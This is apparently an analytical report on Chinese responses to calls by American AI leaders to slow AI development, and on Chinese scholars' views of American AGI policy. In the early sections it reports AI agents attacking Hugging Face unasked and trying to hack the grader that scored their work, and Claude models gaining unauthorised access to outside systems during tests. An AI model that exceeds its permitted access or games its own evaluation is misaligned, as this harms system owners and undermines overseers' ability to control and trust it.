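On 12 September 2026, eight days after the CNAS report reached Chinese readers, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing that the industry had to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company also builds AI models, endorsed the essay.

Chinese commentators had some reason to welcome the calls, because China could more easily catch up with a slower American industry. Most of them instead accused Amodei of the same aims they had already seen behind the chip controls. They had good grounds, because Amodei had also asked Washington to slow China down.

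### The proposal and its condition

Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from a July statement by employees of leading AI companies. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They weren't yet asking anyone to slow down. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

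In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown for two reasons. First, AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, and could soon advance beyond people's ability to control it. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

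The plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". Amodei added that the steps need not happen strictly in that order, and that pacing does not mean halting the training of new models.

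Amodei wanted democracies to slow AI development only as far as they could without losing their lead over China. He wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, and wanted Washington to keep its restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026). He also wanted a crackdown on distillation.

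Trump rejected efforts to slow AI, calling them part of a "SICK conspiracy". The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) quotes him as saying "We're leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". Trump and Amodei disagreed about whether the United States should slow down, but both thought it had to stay ahead.

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit outside evaluators. It would also pace the most advanced work generally and set "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei again ruled out a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He now summarised the third step as seeking coordination with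 China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

### Setting the speed for everyone else

Hu Xijin answered the first essay a day after it appeared, in the column that also discussed the CNAS report. He translated "pacing the frontier" as 为前沿定速, roughly "setting the speed for the frontier", and insisted that this is different from slowing down. One meaning of the phrase, he wrote, is that "we set the rhythm and others follow". He concluded that Americans want to monopolise the technology and also to decide the rules and speed of AI development and who gets the key resources.

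The argument depends on how "pace" is translated. In English, the word can mean setting the speed for others or controlling one's own, and Amodei was using the second sense when he wrote of building AI "at a balanced rate". But the plan supports Hu better than the word does, because democratic countries would first agree on standards and speed limits among themselves, and China would probably be invited afterward. The employees had asked in July for an effort that was international from the start.

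Hu did not believe that Amodei had suddenly discovered a sense of responsibility to humanity. He argued that American companies have built an enormous artificial brain without a matching body of electricity, factories, supply chains and practical uses, so the brain sits idle and gets into mischief. China, he wrote, is growing brain and body together and had 602 million generative AI users by the end of 2025.

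This doesn't explain the Hugging Face attack well. According to Amodei, the agents had tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their work. They were pursuing success at their task in the wrong way, and more power stations wouldn't have prevented that. Hu also explains the slowdown both as a symptom of American disorder and as a plan to control how fast everyone develops AI. These explanations don't fit together easily, but he connects them by saying that Americans want to keep hegemony over AI even while in disarray.

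Hu's old newspaper, *Global Times*, was harsher, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial that Reuters reported in The Straits Times. The editorial said the essay was really meant to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", uphold America's "monopolistic hegemony" and shut China out of global AI governance. The last charge goes too far, since Amodei did want coordination with China, even if he put it last. The editorial's claim that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI is more interesting, because countries that don't share what they learn about failures may well have to repeat them.

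The Foreign Ministry's response, ten days before Xi was due in Washington, was milder. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody, the Associated Press reported. In the published remarks, he did not mention hegemony or say whether AI development should slow down.

### Can anyone win safely?

*Global Times* published a more thoughtful reply late on 14 September. Chen (2026) argued in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* that the shared risks of AI would remain even if the race had a winner. The subheading attributes the view that "no winner can escape AI risks" to an expert, but the article makes this point mostly in the reporter's own words.

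Chen cited the American companies' own disclosures as evidence of danger. Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had announced that its latest model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capability.

Xin Qiang, deputy director of Fudan University's Center for American Studies, told Chen that Americans feared China would catch up even faster if they slowed down or tightened regulation. As a result, he said, they were focusing more on containing China and risked pushing safety aside. He also warned against using AI governance to lock in existing technological advantages. The first criticism applies to Trump, who refused to slow down, and the second to Amodei, who wanted to slow down and stay ahead. The two criticisms are consistent because both men put the lead over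 China first.

The argument directly challenges the claim that "whoever wins AI wins", because the leading country's advantage might not be worth much if it can lose control of its own systems. The same reasoning applies to China, but neither Chen nor the experts quoted suggested that Chinese laboratories should slow down. Ma Jihua, a technology analyst, told Chen that the United States would not be able to constrain China's progress.

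Other experts had told *Global Times* a day earlier that the talk of danger was good for business, in an article reprinted by People's Daily Online, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said companies have strong incentives to make AI seem more dangerous than it is. He said a company gains political importance and a higher valuation when governments regard it as "strategic infrastructure". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open models.

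Commercial interest could explain why Anthropic wants to restrict Chinese access to chips and American models, but it explains less well why the company would let outsiders inspect its laboratories or accept a legal limit on its fastest research. Critics such as the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, quoted in the same article, reply that Amodei's proposals would concentrate power in Anthropic's hands. Liu did say that long-term risks deserve serious attention.

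### The industry's own argument

Guancha's article of 20 September on hawkish American AI companies repeated The Guardian's observation that Trump had rejected Amodei's request for a slower pace using the industry's own argument. Anthropic, OpenAI and others had argued for years that even mild regulation or a slower pace would give China an opening.

The article calls Amodei the loudest promoter of a hard line on China, while Altman and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta treat the contest more as business. It says Jensen Huang of Nvidia supports using Chinese models and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind rarely speaks about China in public. According to the article, Anthropic has spent millions of dollars lobbying for regulation but has made clear it will oppose any policy it thinks would help China overtake the United States.

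Guancha is less careful with more extreme Americans. It includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, because he has said that the United States should be willing to bomb foreign data centres. Yudkowsky proposed this in 2023 to enforce a worldwide ban on large training runs, not to keep the United States ahead of China. The ban would have shut down American training runs too.

An expert quoted in The Guardian criticized Anthropic for tying together two questions that could be discussed separately, AI safety and economic competition. This matters in Beijing because a Chinese official who agreed with everything Amodei wrote about runaway agents would still have to reject a proposal that included chip controls on China.

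That is probably why no Chinese official or scholar appears to have welcomed the call in public. The general idea did attract some interest. An analysis from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance had described the rationale for an earlier Anthropic proposal, a conditional pause, as pragmatic. Under that proposal, laboratories in several countries would have to stop together, subject to verification, so both the United States and China would have to take part. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, cited Amodei's admission that pacing AI development globally requires China's cooperation, but only to argue that it contradicted the rest of the essay.

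Anthropic had also lost some goodwill in May, when it published a paper urging Washington to do more to keep China from catching up. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the paper ill-timed and criticized the company for not advocating dialogue. In September Amodei advocated some dialogue alongside the same restrictions, but the Chinese response was no warmer. Scholars may also have been cautious because a top Chinese security official published an essay on 13 September accusing "certain nations" of using their AI advantages to hinder other countries' innovation.

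### A slower race with a longer lead

The Chinese charge is stronger when judged by relative speed. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the United States leads China by 5 points on some measure of AI capability and both countries gain 10 points a year. If pacing cuts the American rate to 7 points and tighter controls cut the Chinese rate to 4, the American lead grows to 14 points after three years, even though American progress has slowed.

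Amodei wrote that the measures against China would slow it "enough to widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", which he considered the period when AI would matter most geopolitically. That is a bid for advantage, and planning for a wider lead in the most important years comes close to seeking a decisive one. *Global Times* printed Amodei's sentence in the article carried by People's Daily Online, but its experts interpreted the proposals as containment and commercial self-interest.

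Anthropic's May paper, published before the call for a slowdown, already described America's task as largely "to avoid squandering our advantage". Beijing might worry more about a possibility raised in *America First*, an American newsletter essay, which speculates that companies could slow the release of new capabilities without slowing their internal research nearly as much. Progress in open models elsewhere might then slow as well, and American companies would keep their lead. A Chinese official watching from outside would find it hard to tell a real slowdown from one that affected only public releases.

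Amodei's defenders can answer that no government would slow down without some assurance about its rival. John Strand, who owns an American security company, told TechRadar (*Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*) that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will do it too. Bauschard, a critic of Amodei, accepts in *The Race to What?* (2026) that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. If Washington can't check what Chinese laboratories are doing, a lead gives it some protection against being deceived. Trump refused a slowdown that came with this protection, so he would hardly have accepted one without it.

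This is a good argument for keeping a lead, but not for lengthening it. In the invented example, if both countries slowed to 7 points a year, the gap would stay at 5 and the United States would be no more exposed than before. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* explains that the campaign group Pause AI wants something similar, an international pause under an enforceable treaty that China would also sign. It also estimates that the safety rules campaigners actually propose would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, compared with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. If that is roughly right, Washington could be quite cautious and still keep its lead without any new restrictions on China.

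Amodei could reply that cheating would be easy and that a treaty with a government he distrusts needs a bigger margin of safety. Beijing has the same problem with Washington. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. A country falling further behind every year might refuse any limit on its own work, which would make the third step of the plan harder. Aschenbrenner had assumed the opposite, that China would accept a deal once it had clearly lost. Neither view has much evidence.

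The Chinese commentators were therefore mostly right about what the proposal would do to China. They were less convincing when they treated safety as a pretext, because the evaluators and speed limits would constrain Anthropic itself, and Amodei based his fear of runaway agents on incidents that *Global Times* also took seriously.

### What Xi and Trump agreed

The two governments were meanwhile negotiating about a narrower set of risks. Trump and Xi had agreed at their May summit to start government talks on AI, and officials planned discussions in mid-September on the risks of the most advanced systems.

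After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs but quoted analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. Amodei applauded the incident channel in his second essay.

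Accounts of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the presidents had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into what it meant. The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement, saying that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

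Xinhua's English record of the meeting, which Guangming Online carried as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's proposal, though it reports a joint agreement to draw up an action plan for relations in general. The record doesn't mention guardrails or a military pledge.

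The pledge Bessent described may still have been real, since Chinese summit reports usually concentrate on what Xi said, and a promise to keep AI under human control could easily cover military decisions. But Xinhua's account doesn't mention China accepting any specific limit on its armed forces. The two sides may also use different names for the subject. The White House had announced in September that both leaders would use "super intelligence", but in Xinhua's account only Trump uses that term, while Xi speaks of "artificial intelligence".

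Neither the incident channel nor the reported military pledge would slow an AI laboratory in either country. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump again opposed global regulation of AI on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent insisted in an interview that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

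## What Chinese policy scholars say drives American AGI policy

Chinese ministries often accuse the United States of wanting to dominate AI, but they seldom say why it would want to. Chinese scholars offer several explanations: alarm at China's progress, Donald Trump's desire for power, Silicon Valley's need for investors, and a faith in machines that one professor compares to the Daoist search for immortality.

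Some of these scholars have regular contact with officials. Di Dongsheng of Renmin University often exchanges views with the Foreign Ministry and the state planning agency, according to the translators of Di's essay. Tsinghua University's security centre, CISS, does research commissioned by the foreign, science and finance ministries, according to the centre's description of its AI project. Officials have therefore probably heard some of these explanations, whether or not they accept them.

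### Locking in the gap

The most alarming account of American aims comes from Lu Chuanying, a professor of international relations at Tongji University in Shanghai, and Cai Yue, a doctoral student there. In *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* ("The new stage of the China-US AI contest in the Trump 2.0 period", 2025), they argue that in Trump's second term the American goal changed from "staying ahead" (继续领先) to "locking in the gap" (锁死差距).

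These scholars reason that Washington could be content with a relative lead while American technology was a generation ahead. Once Chinese models such as DeepSeek's came close in performance, a relative lead no longer guaranteed a strategic advantage. In their view, Washington therefore set out to block China's access to technology and monopolise resources until China could never close the gap.

Lu and Cai Yue also describe pressures inside the United States. Companies had spent enormous sums on AI without knowing whether they would earn the money back, which gave the administration a reason to relax regulation. A "technology right" around Trump's adviser David Sacks had gained unprecedented influence and argued that safety rules would give the initiative to America's rivals.

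They write that Washington's methods have grown from a "small yard, high fence" into a "big yard with deep walls" (大院深墙) around companies, finance, computing power and people. By 29 September 2025 the Entity List had 3,163 entries, and a new rule extended it to subsidiaries at least half owned by a listed company. They consider even the reopening of H20 sales that summer a form of control. Washington took about 15 per cent of the revenue and demanded checks on where the chips went, while the sales took business from Huawei.

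This comes closer to the decisive-advantage reading than the ministries' replies on chips or distillation. But it covers only half of the definition, a lead that rivals could never reverse. Lu and Cai Yue don't say what Washington would do to countries that could no longer resist it, and their article doesn't discuss AGI. The English abstract is milder and mentions only a shift towards "strategic supremacy".

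The article's evidence supports the aim it attributes to American policy better than the date it gives for that aim. In 2022, before DeepSeek existed, Jake Sullivan had already called for the largest possible lead. Several of the article's examples of Trump's policy come from Biden's presidency, including a tightening of "Buy American" rules in February 2024. It dates a Pentagon command plan to 2025, but the source in its own footnote is from March 2022. Two months after the article appeared, Trump offered China the H200, which fits poorly with an aim of locking in a gap, even though he kept back the best chips.

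Lu and Cai Yue's advice is surprisingly mild after such a grim diagnosis. They say China should build its own AI industry and rely on open models, which no chip embargo can stop. It should also work with the United States to manage competition in basic research, study risks, look for complementary civilian uses, and prepare for crises. This advice makes more sense if they expect the American strategy to fail, and they do call the attempt to hold China back short-sighted.

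### Power for the country and for Trump

Cai Cuihong, the Fudan professor who divided American technology policy into three stages, offers a different explanation in *从技术到权力* ("From technology to power", 2026), written with Wang Yibo, a master's student. They argue that Obama, Biden and Trump in his first term all treated AI as a tool, though they differed over how far to promote and regulate it. They say that Trump, in his second term, treats AI as power itself.

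Cai Cuihong and Wang say that both national power and Trump's personal power drive American AGI policy. They write that leadership in AI is now a measure of a country's strength, alongside its economic output and military spending. In their account, Trump displays his personal power by cancelling Biden's orders and choosing officials for loyalty over expertise.

The paper is most useful on how this works abroad. Biden chose partners partly for their democratic values, whereas Trump accepts almost any government that adopts American AI and follows American export rules. Examples include a partnership with the United Arab Emirates, the Pax Silica supply-chain group launched in December 2025, and a planned "Tech Corps" of Americans who would help developing countries use American systems. Countries cannot easily replace chips and data centres once they depend on them, so Cai Cuihong and Wang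 expect ordinary business ties to become a hierarchy with Washington at the top. Their argument strengthens the hegemony reading by explaining how AI exports could produce American dominance. The paper also has better evidence of rebuilt alliances than Lu and Cai Yue, who relied mainly on groupings that began under Biden.

The best evidence that Trump's personal power drives American AGI policy is the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in March 2026, after the company objected to the armed forces using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Cai Cuihong and Wang think Trump saw the objection as a challenge to his authority. Their explanation is more convincing than Zhou Li's account of conflict inside the government, because a government that cared only about its lead over China would be unlikely to punish one of its strongest AI companies.

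But the theory is hard to test, because both looser and tighter regulation would confirm it. In May 2026 The New York Times reported that the White House was considering government reviews of new models, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos proved able to find software flaws and combine them into attacks. Cai Cuihong and Wang cite this as further evidence, arguing that Trump frees companies that add to his power and restrains those that threaten it. Any government, however, might want to inspect a model that can break into computers.

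It also matters to Beijing whether American AI policy mainly serves Trump's authority or national power. If it serves his authority, a deal with him could change a lot and the policy might not outlast him. If it serves national power, the next president will probably continue it. In an August interview with Guancha.cn, Cai Cuihong leaned towards the second view, saying that Americans disagree about how to compete with China but not about whether to. Republicans fear that regulating early will make the US lose the contest, while Democrats fear that unregulated AI will cause social disorder and eventually damage innovation.

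AGI appears in the paper only in passing, as a risk that people discuss. Cai Cuihong and Wang mention that Jacob Helberg moved from the technology company Palantir to a senior post in the State Department, but not that he had sat on the commission that called for an AI Manhattan Project, a connection that would have helped their argument.

### Models in America, applications in China

In a later essay, *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence*, published in June 2026, Lu Chuanying describes an American "model-centric path" and a Chinese "general-purpose infrastructure path" (Lu, 2026). In Lu's account, Americans treat AGI as the ultimate goal, concentrate resources on making models more capable, and expect the leader's technology to set the world's standards. The US government plans, funds basic research and regulates safety, but a handful of companies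 do most of the development. In China, the state builds computing networks and opens up factories and public services to AI, so that AI's capabilities spread through the economy.

The Chinese text, in Tsinghua's June collection, has a play on words that is lost in English. Lu mostly writes "AGI" in Latin letters, which makes clear that he means the strong sense. But he calls the Chinese path 通用基础设施道路 ("general infrastructure path"), using the same word for "general", 通用, as in 通用人工智能 ("artificial general intelligence"). The term's two meanings thus in effect describe two national strategies.

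Lu attributes the difference between the American and Chinese approaches more to institutions than to ambition. Nobody knows which technique will produce AGI, when it will arrive or what it will do to society. Markets alone may put too much money into one technique, so both countries need some way to sustain a long search. Lu considers both approaches rational. The American approach may produce breakthroughs sooner but could get stuck if its favoured technique stops working. The Chinese approach is steadier, but coordination is expensive and breakthroughs are harder to predict.

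The weak point in Lu's account is his claim that AGI is the goal of American policy. He traces the groundwork to a 2016 Obama administration report and includes the Genesis Mission, which does not aim at AGI. He also describes Stargate as the cornerstone of a January 2025 executive order on AI infrastructure, but Biden signed that order a week before the companies announced Stargate.

AGI is more clearly a goal of American companies than of the government. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) reported that the Trump administration had so far seemed more sceptical about AGI than Biden's. If so, Lu's model-centric path describes American industry better than the White House.

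At a forum in Shanghai in May, Lu (2026), in *China-US AGI Development Should Not Be Framed as a Simple Binary Opposition*, said that the American and Chinese paths to AGI might converge and that forecasts of AGI's arrival were generally "overly optimistic". Cai Cuihong likewise told Guancha.cn that contrasting American research with Chinese applications was "excessively binary", because the United States was catching up on power grids and uses in manufacturing while China was strengthening its frontier models and chips.

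The June essay is much gentler than the October 2025 article, in which Lu accused Washington of trying to make its lead impossible to close. The two are compatible, because a country can pursue an aggressive aim by rational means. The May summit, which took place between the two publications, may also have softened the wording.

### Money, confidence and the singularity

Song-Chun Zhu of Peking University attributes American strength partly to the story people tell about it. In a January 2025 interview translated by CSET, he told a financial site run by the state's China News Service that the competition over AGI was also a struggle for "control of the narrative" (叙事权).

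Zhu argues that the dominant American story about AGI reinforces itself. The story is that AGI requires huge amounts of data, computing power and chips, which other countries cannot match. In Zhu's account, companies and individuals elsewhere lose confidence, invest cautiously and innovate more slowly, while international capital flows to the United States and funds research and new industry there. The technological gap then widens, which makes the story look true. Zhu describes who benefits from the story but does not show that anyone in Washington designed it.

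Some evidence fits this account. Cai Cuihong cites Stanford's AI Index, which put private American investment in AI at about 23 times China's in 2025, though the comparison leaves out Chinese state funds. DeepSeek's success, within weeks of the interview, also showed that the barriers were lower than many investors had thought. But the barriers are partly real. Washington delayed Chinese models in November 2026 by restricting access to chips, which would not have worked if chips mattered so little. And DeepSeek succeeded with a large language model, the kind of system Zhu thinks China should stop copying.

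Zhu supports the goal of AGI but doubts the American route to it. He directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which, according to a CSET study, has chosen to study cognition and "small data" rather than build very large language models. This gives him a professional interest in persuading Beijing that the American method is overrated. In March 2023 he proposed to China's top political advisory body that the country pursue AGI as it had once pursued nuclear weapons and satellites. ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’* quotes him as calling AGI's influence "equivalent to the 'atomic bomb'" in information technology. This was 20 months before the American commission made its own comparison with the Manhattan Project.

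Di Dongsheng is more doubtful about AGI itself. In the September 2025 essay that urged China to win over developing countries, Di compares American AI research to a Daoist's pursuit of immortality. Di writes that Americans expect a general model to suddenly reach enlightenment, the "singularity", after which it would match or surpass the best experts in every field and keep improving itself. In their view, it could then crush a less advanced rival, which Di calls a "dimension reduction strike", a phrase from Liu Cixin's science fiction. Americans therefore fear that China will reach that point first, and hope to win the whole contest by reaching it themselves.

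This is almost the whole decisive-advantage reading, presented as a description of what Americans believe. Di thinks they are probably wrong, because AI may get ever closer to the singularity without reaching it. He also thinks the dream may mainly comfort an American technology industry that is losing ground to Chinese competitors. He writes that China prefers AI that works like an experienced craftsman, and he attributes the difference to Chinese people's deep-rooted lack of belief in gods. This explanation is weak because, by his own account, DeepSeek followed the Americans into general-purpose AI, and Zhu had asked Beijing for a national AGI programme.

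Di also expected the money to run out. He thought most well-known AI companies other than Nvidia had little prospect of profit, and that Nvidia and its customers were supporting one another through debt, valuations and orders. He predicted that speculative hysteria would peak during China's 2026–2030 five-year plan and that the bubble would then burst. He advised investors to move into gold, silver and Chinese currency.

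Part of Di's evidence soon became outdated. He wrote that some firms had found AI less efficient at coding than ordinary programmers, but by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. It is still unclear whether his financial forecast will prove right. In March 2026, Fortune's Chinese edition reported that John Higgins, an economist at Capital Economics, thought one AI bubble had already burst, because technology shares had become much cheaper relative to profits since October. This was not the crash Di forecast, as Nvidia's quarterly revenue was still 73 per cent higher than a year before. But Higgins also worried about a second bubble, in the profits themselves, which is similar to Di's point about companies that finance their own customers.

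Other Chinese commentators share the concern. Qiao Xiao wrote on Huanqiu in 2026 that technology companies invest in AI laboratories, which spend the money on those same companies' chips and cloud services. In *Three warnings of the U.S.'s AI predicament* (2026), Shen Yan, an economist at Peking University, also advised China to tie AI investment to the real economy and make sure its electricity supply keeps up. Di pays less attention to this danger in China. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the German think tank MERICS who introduced the translation, suggests that China may have its own AI bubble. She calls Xi's belief that AI can fix the country's problems "no less messianic" than the American pursuit of superintelligence.

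The commercial explanation could be true even without a bubble. The Wire China article points out that American companies use the race with China to ask for more energy infrastructure, fewer state regulations and access to copyrighted data. Those requests are easier to explain by self-interest than by faith in a singularity, though an executive could easily have both motives.

### Shared danger

Scholars who talk regularly with Americans tend to put more weight on shared risks. Since October 2019, CISS and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds of unofficial expert talks, known as a Track 2 dialogue, on AI and security. Each side has also published three reports on AI terms, a sensible step because AGI means different things in Chinese and English. In June 2026, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) drew on those discussions in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial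 Intelligence in China and the U.S*.

Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, argues that Washington has moved from governing innovation to strategic competition, and that talk of "winning the AI race" now dominates. Xiao sees more than aggression in this shift, since no major power wants to fall behind in such an important technology. But AI can help attackers break into computer systems or make biological weapons, and neither country can contain those dangers alone. A government might also mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack. Xiao therefore wants joint discussions on safety testing and better communication about serious incidents. The two governments announced an incident channel that September, though there is no evidence that the essay influenced them.

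Sun Chenghao, also at CISS, is more hopeful about American motives. He thinks both American parties see a need to engage China on AI, citing the official talks in Geneva in May 2024, the agreement with Biden that November to keep nuclear weapons under human control, and the 2025 summit in Busan. Sun adds that Trump wants to be known as a peace president. He suggests persuading Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle of human control over nuclear weapons, and extending it to other strategic weapons. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic.

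Unlike most of these scholars, Qi Haotian of Peking University attributes the same motive to Beijing as to Washington. He writes that neither country is "motivated merely by a desire to preserve the status quo" in military AI. Both want to change the balance in their own favour, he argues, so they could "win the race but lose security". Better AI for finding and striking targets might tempt the stronger side to destroy the other's nuclear forces, and the weaker side might then feel pressure to use its weapons before losing them. Qi does not say which country is stronger, but the scenario resembles the decisive military advantage that Aschenbrenner expected from superintelligence.

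The collection is not a neutral sample of Chinese opinion, because people who take part in such dialogues usually believe in them and because dialogue was official policy by June 2026. Xiao was more suspicious at other times, as in the September comments on Amodei's proposals.

### Do they disagree about motives or remedies?

They disagree about both, though not always in the way that the tone of their writing suggests.

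| Scholars | What drives American policy | What Americans want | Main advice to Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and Cai Yue | Security fears and the technology right | A gap China cannot close | Build its own industry, cooperate on risks |
| Cai Cuihong and Wang | Trump and the state | National and personal power | Technological autonomy, ties with developing countries |
| Lu, June 2026 | A few companies with state support | AGI and control of standards | Coordinate resources, allow several techniques |
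| Zhu | A story that attracts capital | Not stated | A Chinese route to AGI |
| Di | Faith in the singularity, and speculation | A breakthrough before China | Subsidise Chinese AI abroad |
| Xiao and Sun | Great-power rivalry | To lead, but also to limit risks | Joint work on safety |

None of these scholars doubts that Americans want to lead, but they differ over whether the lead could become permanent. Lu and Cai Yue think Washington wants a permanent lead but do not mention AGI as the means. Di thinks Americans hope to gain one through AGI but doubts that AGI will arrive as they expect. Cai Cuihong told Guancha.cn that AI competition is not "a single contest that is settled once and for all". None of them says both that Americans are seeking a permanent lead through AGI and that they have a serious chance of getting it.

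The scholars' remedies conflict most clearly over how China should deal with other countries. Di wants China to grab markets early, at a loss if necessary, and to use diplomatic pressure. Cai Cuihong says China should not try to pull middle powers such as France and Japan onto its side, or replace their dependence on America with dependence on China. Zhu's national AGI programme also fits poorly with Di's preference for practical tools and Lu's wish to avoid betting on a single breakthrough.

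Much of the other advice is similar, even where the diagnoses differ widely. Self-reliance, open models, help for developing countries and talks on safety were all official policy by 2026. Since Chinese experts rarely contradict settled policy, an expert's advice may be weak evidence of how threatening he or she considers the United States.

A financial crash would be a better test of these explanations. If speculation mainly drives the American pursuit of AGI, as Di suggests, the effort should shrink when investors leave. If either Lu and Cai Yue or Cai Cuihong and Wang are right, the US government would have strong reasons to fund it itself.

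## Whether Chinese officials believe AGI would be decisive

Chinese scholars who write publicly about American AGI policy mostly don't expect AGI to settle the contest between the two countries. Officials may think differently, and their views affect how Beijing would react to an American AGI project. An official who regards AGI as distant, or as one more useful technology, can dismiss the project as a waste of money or a cover for containing China. One who expects AGI soon, and believes the first country to build it will stay ahead permanently, would see the project as a grave threat and might consider sabotage worth the risk.

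Someone can believe that AGI is coming soon and would be dangerous without believing that it would give the first country to build it a decisive advantage. There is a fair amount of public evidence about the first two beliefs in China, but very little about the third.

### The dispute over policy documents

In *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, found almost no mention of AGI in Beijing's main AI policies. The national AI plan of 2017 mentions it once, in passing. The "AI Plus" programme does not refer to it directly, and Xi did not mention it at the April 2025 study session on AI held by the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body. In April 2026 Chan told a congressional committee that AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal, in testimony published as *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026).

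Chan offers three explanations. First, people in China are less sure than Americans that current methods will lead to AGI, or lead there soon. Second, those who do discuss AGI rarely think the winner takes all. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at a conference in Beijing that Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical approach once someone has shown that it works. Third, officials seem to think of AI as they think of electricity or the internet, which nobody "won". The second explanation is the most relevant to whether AGI would give a decisive advantage, but Chan's evidence for it comes from company scientists, not officials.

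Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, had reached the opposite conclusion four months earlier. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) argues that China is pursuing both frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption, and that each supports the other, so a document that focuses on factories and hospitals doesn't show that Beijing is indifferent to AGI. Johnson points to Song-Chun Zhu's state-backed institute, founded in 2020, to AGI plans in Beijing and Anhui, and to a Shanghai programme of April 2025 that divides AGI into subfields such as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. He also points to the AI Plus plan, which sets milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

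The argument about the two pillars is sensible, but the evidence that AGI is the goal is much weaker. Many of Johnson's documents use 通用人工智能, which can also mean "general-purpose AI". He sometimes translates it as "general AI" himself, but still counts those documents as evidence that China is pursuing AGI. Chan also read the Beijing city measures and thought they hardly differed from ordinary AI policy. Johnson infers the ambition even where the term is missing. He treats an industry ministry order about "general large models" as a sign that AGI had entered industrial strategy, and calls Xi's remarks in April 2025 a "tacit endorsement" of AGI. If a document can support his theory without mentioning AGI, it is hard to see what kind of document would count against the theory.

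Johnson's translation also makes Xi sound more like an American. He quotes Xi telling the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", but the Chinese, 占领先机、赢得优势, is closer to "get in early and gain an edge" and has no word for "decisive". Elsewhere in the article he translates the phrase as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage". State television stressed self-reliance and an "application-oriented approach" in its headline on the session, according to Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute.

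The evidence sceptics cite most is less clear than they suggest. In spring 2023 the Politburo called for the development of 通用人工智能. A couple of months later, *People's Daily* explained the term by contrasting it with specialised AI, as noted in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 between a believer and a sceptic about Chinese AGI ambitions. The sceptic concludes that the leaders didn't have superhuman machines in mind, and Chan uses the same *People's Daily* article to argue that they meant "general AI". But the passage Chan quotes also calls this kind of AI "strong AI" and describes it as able to generalise in a human-like way, which is well short of superintelligence but more than a versatile chatbot.

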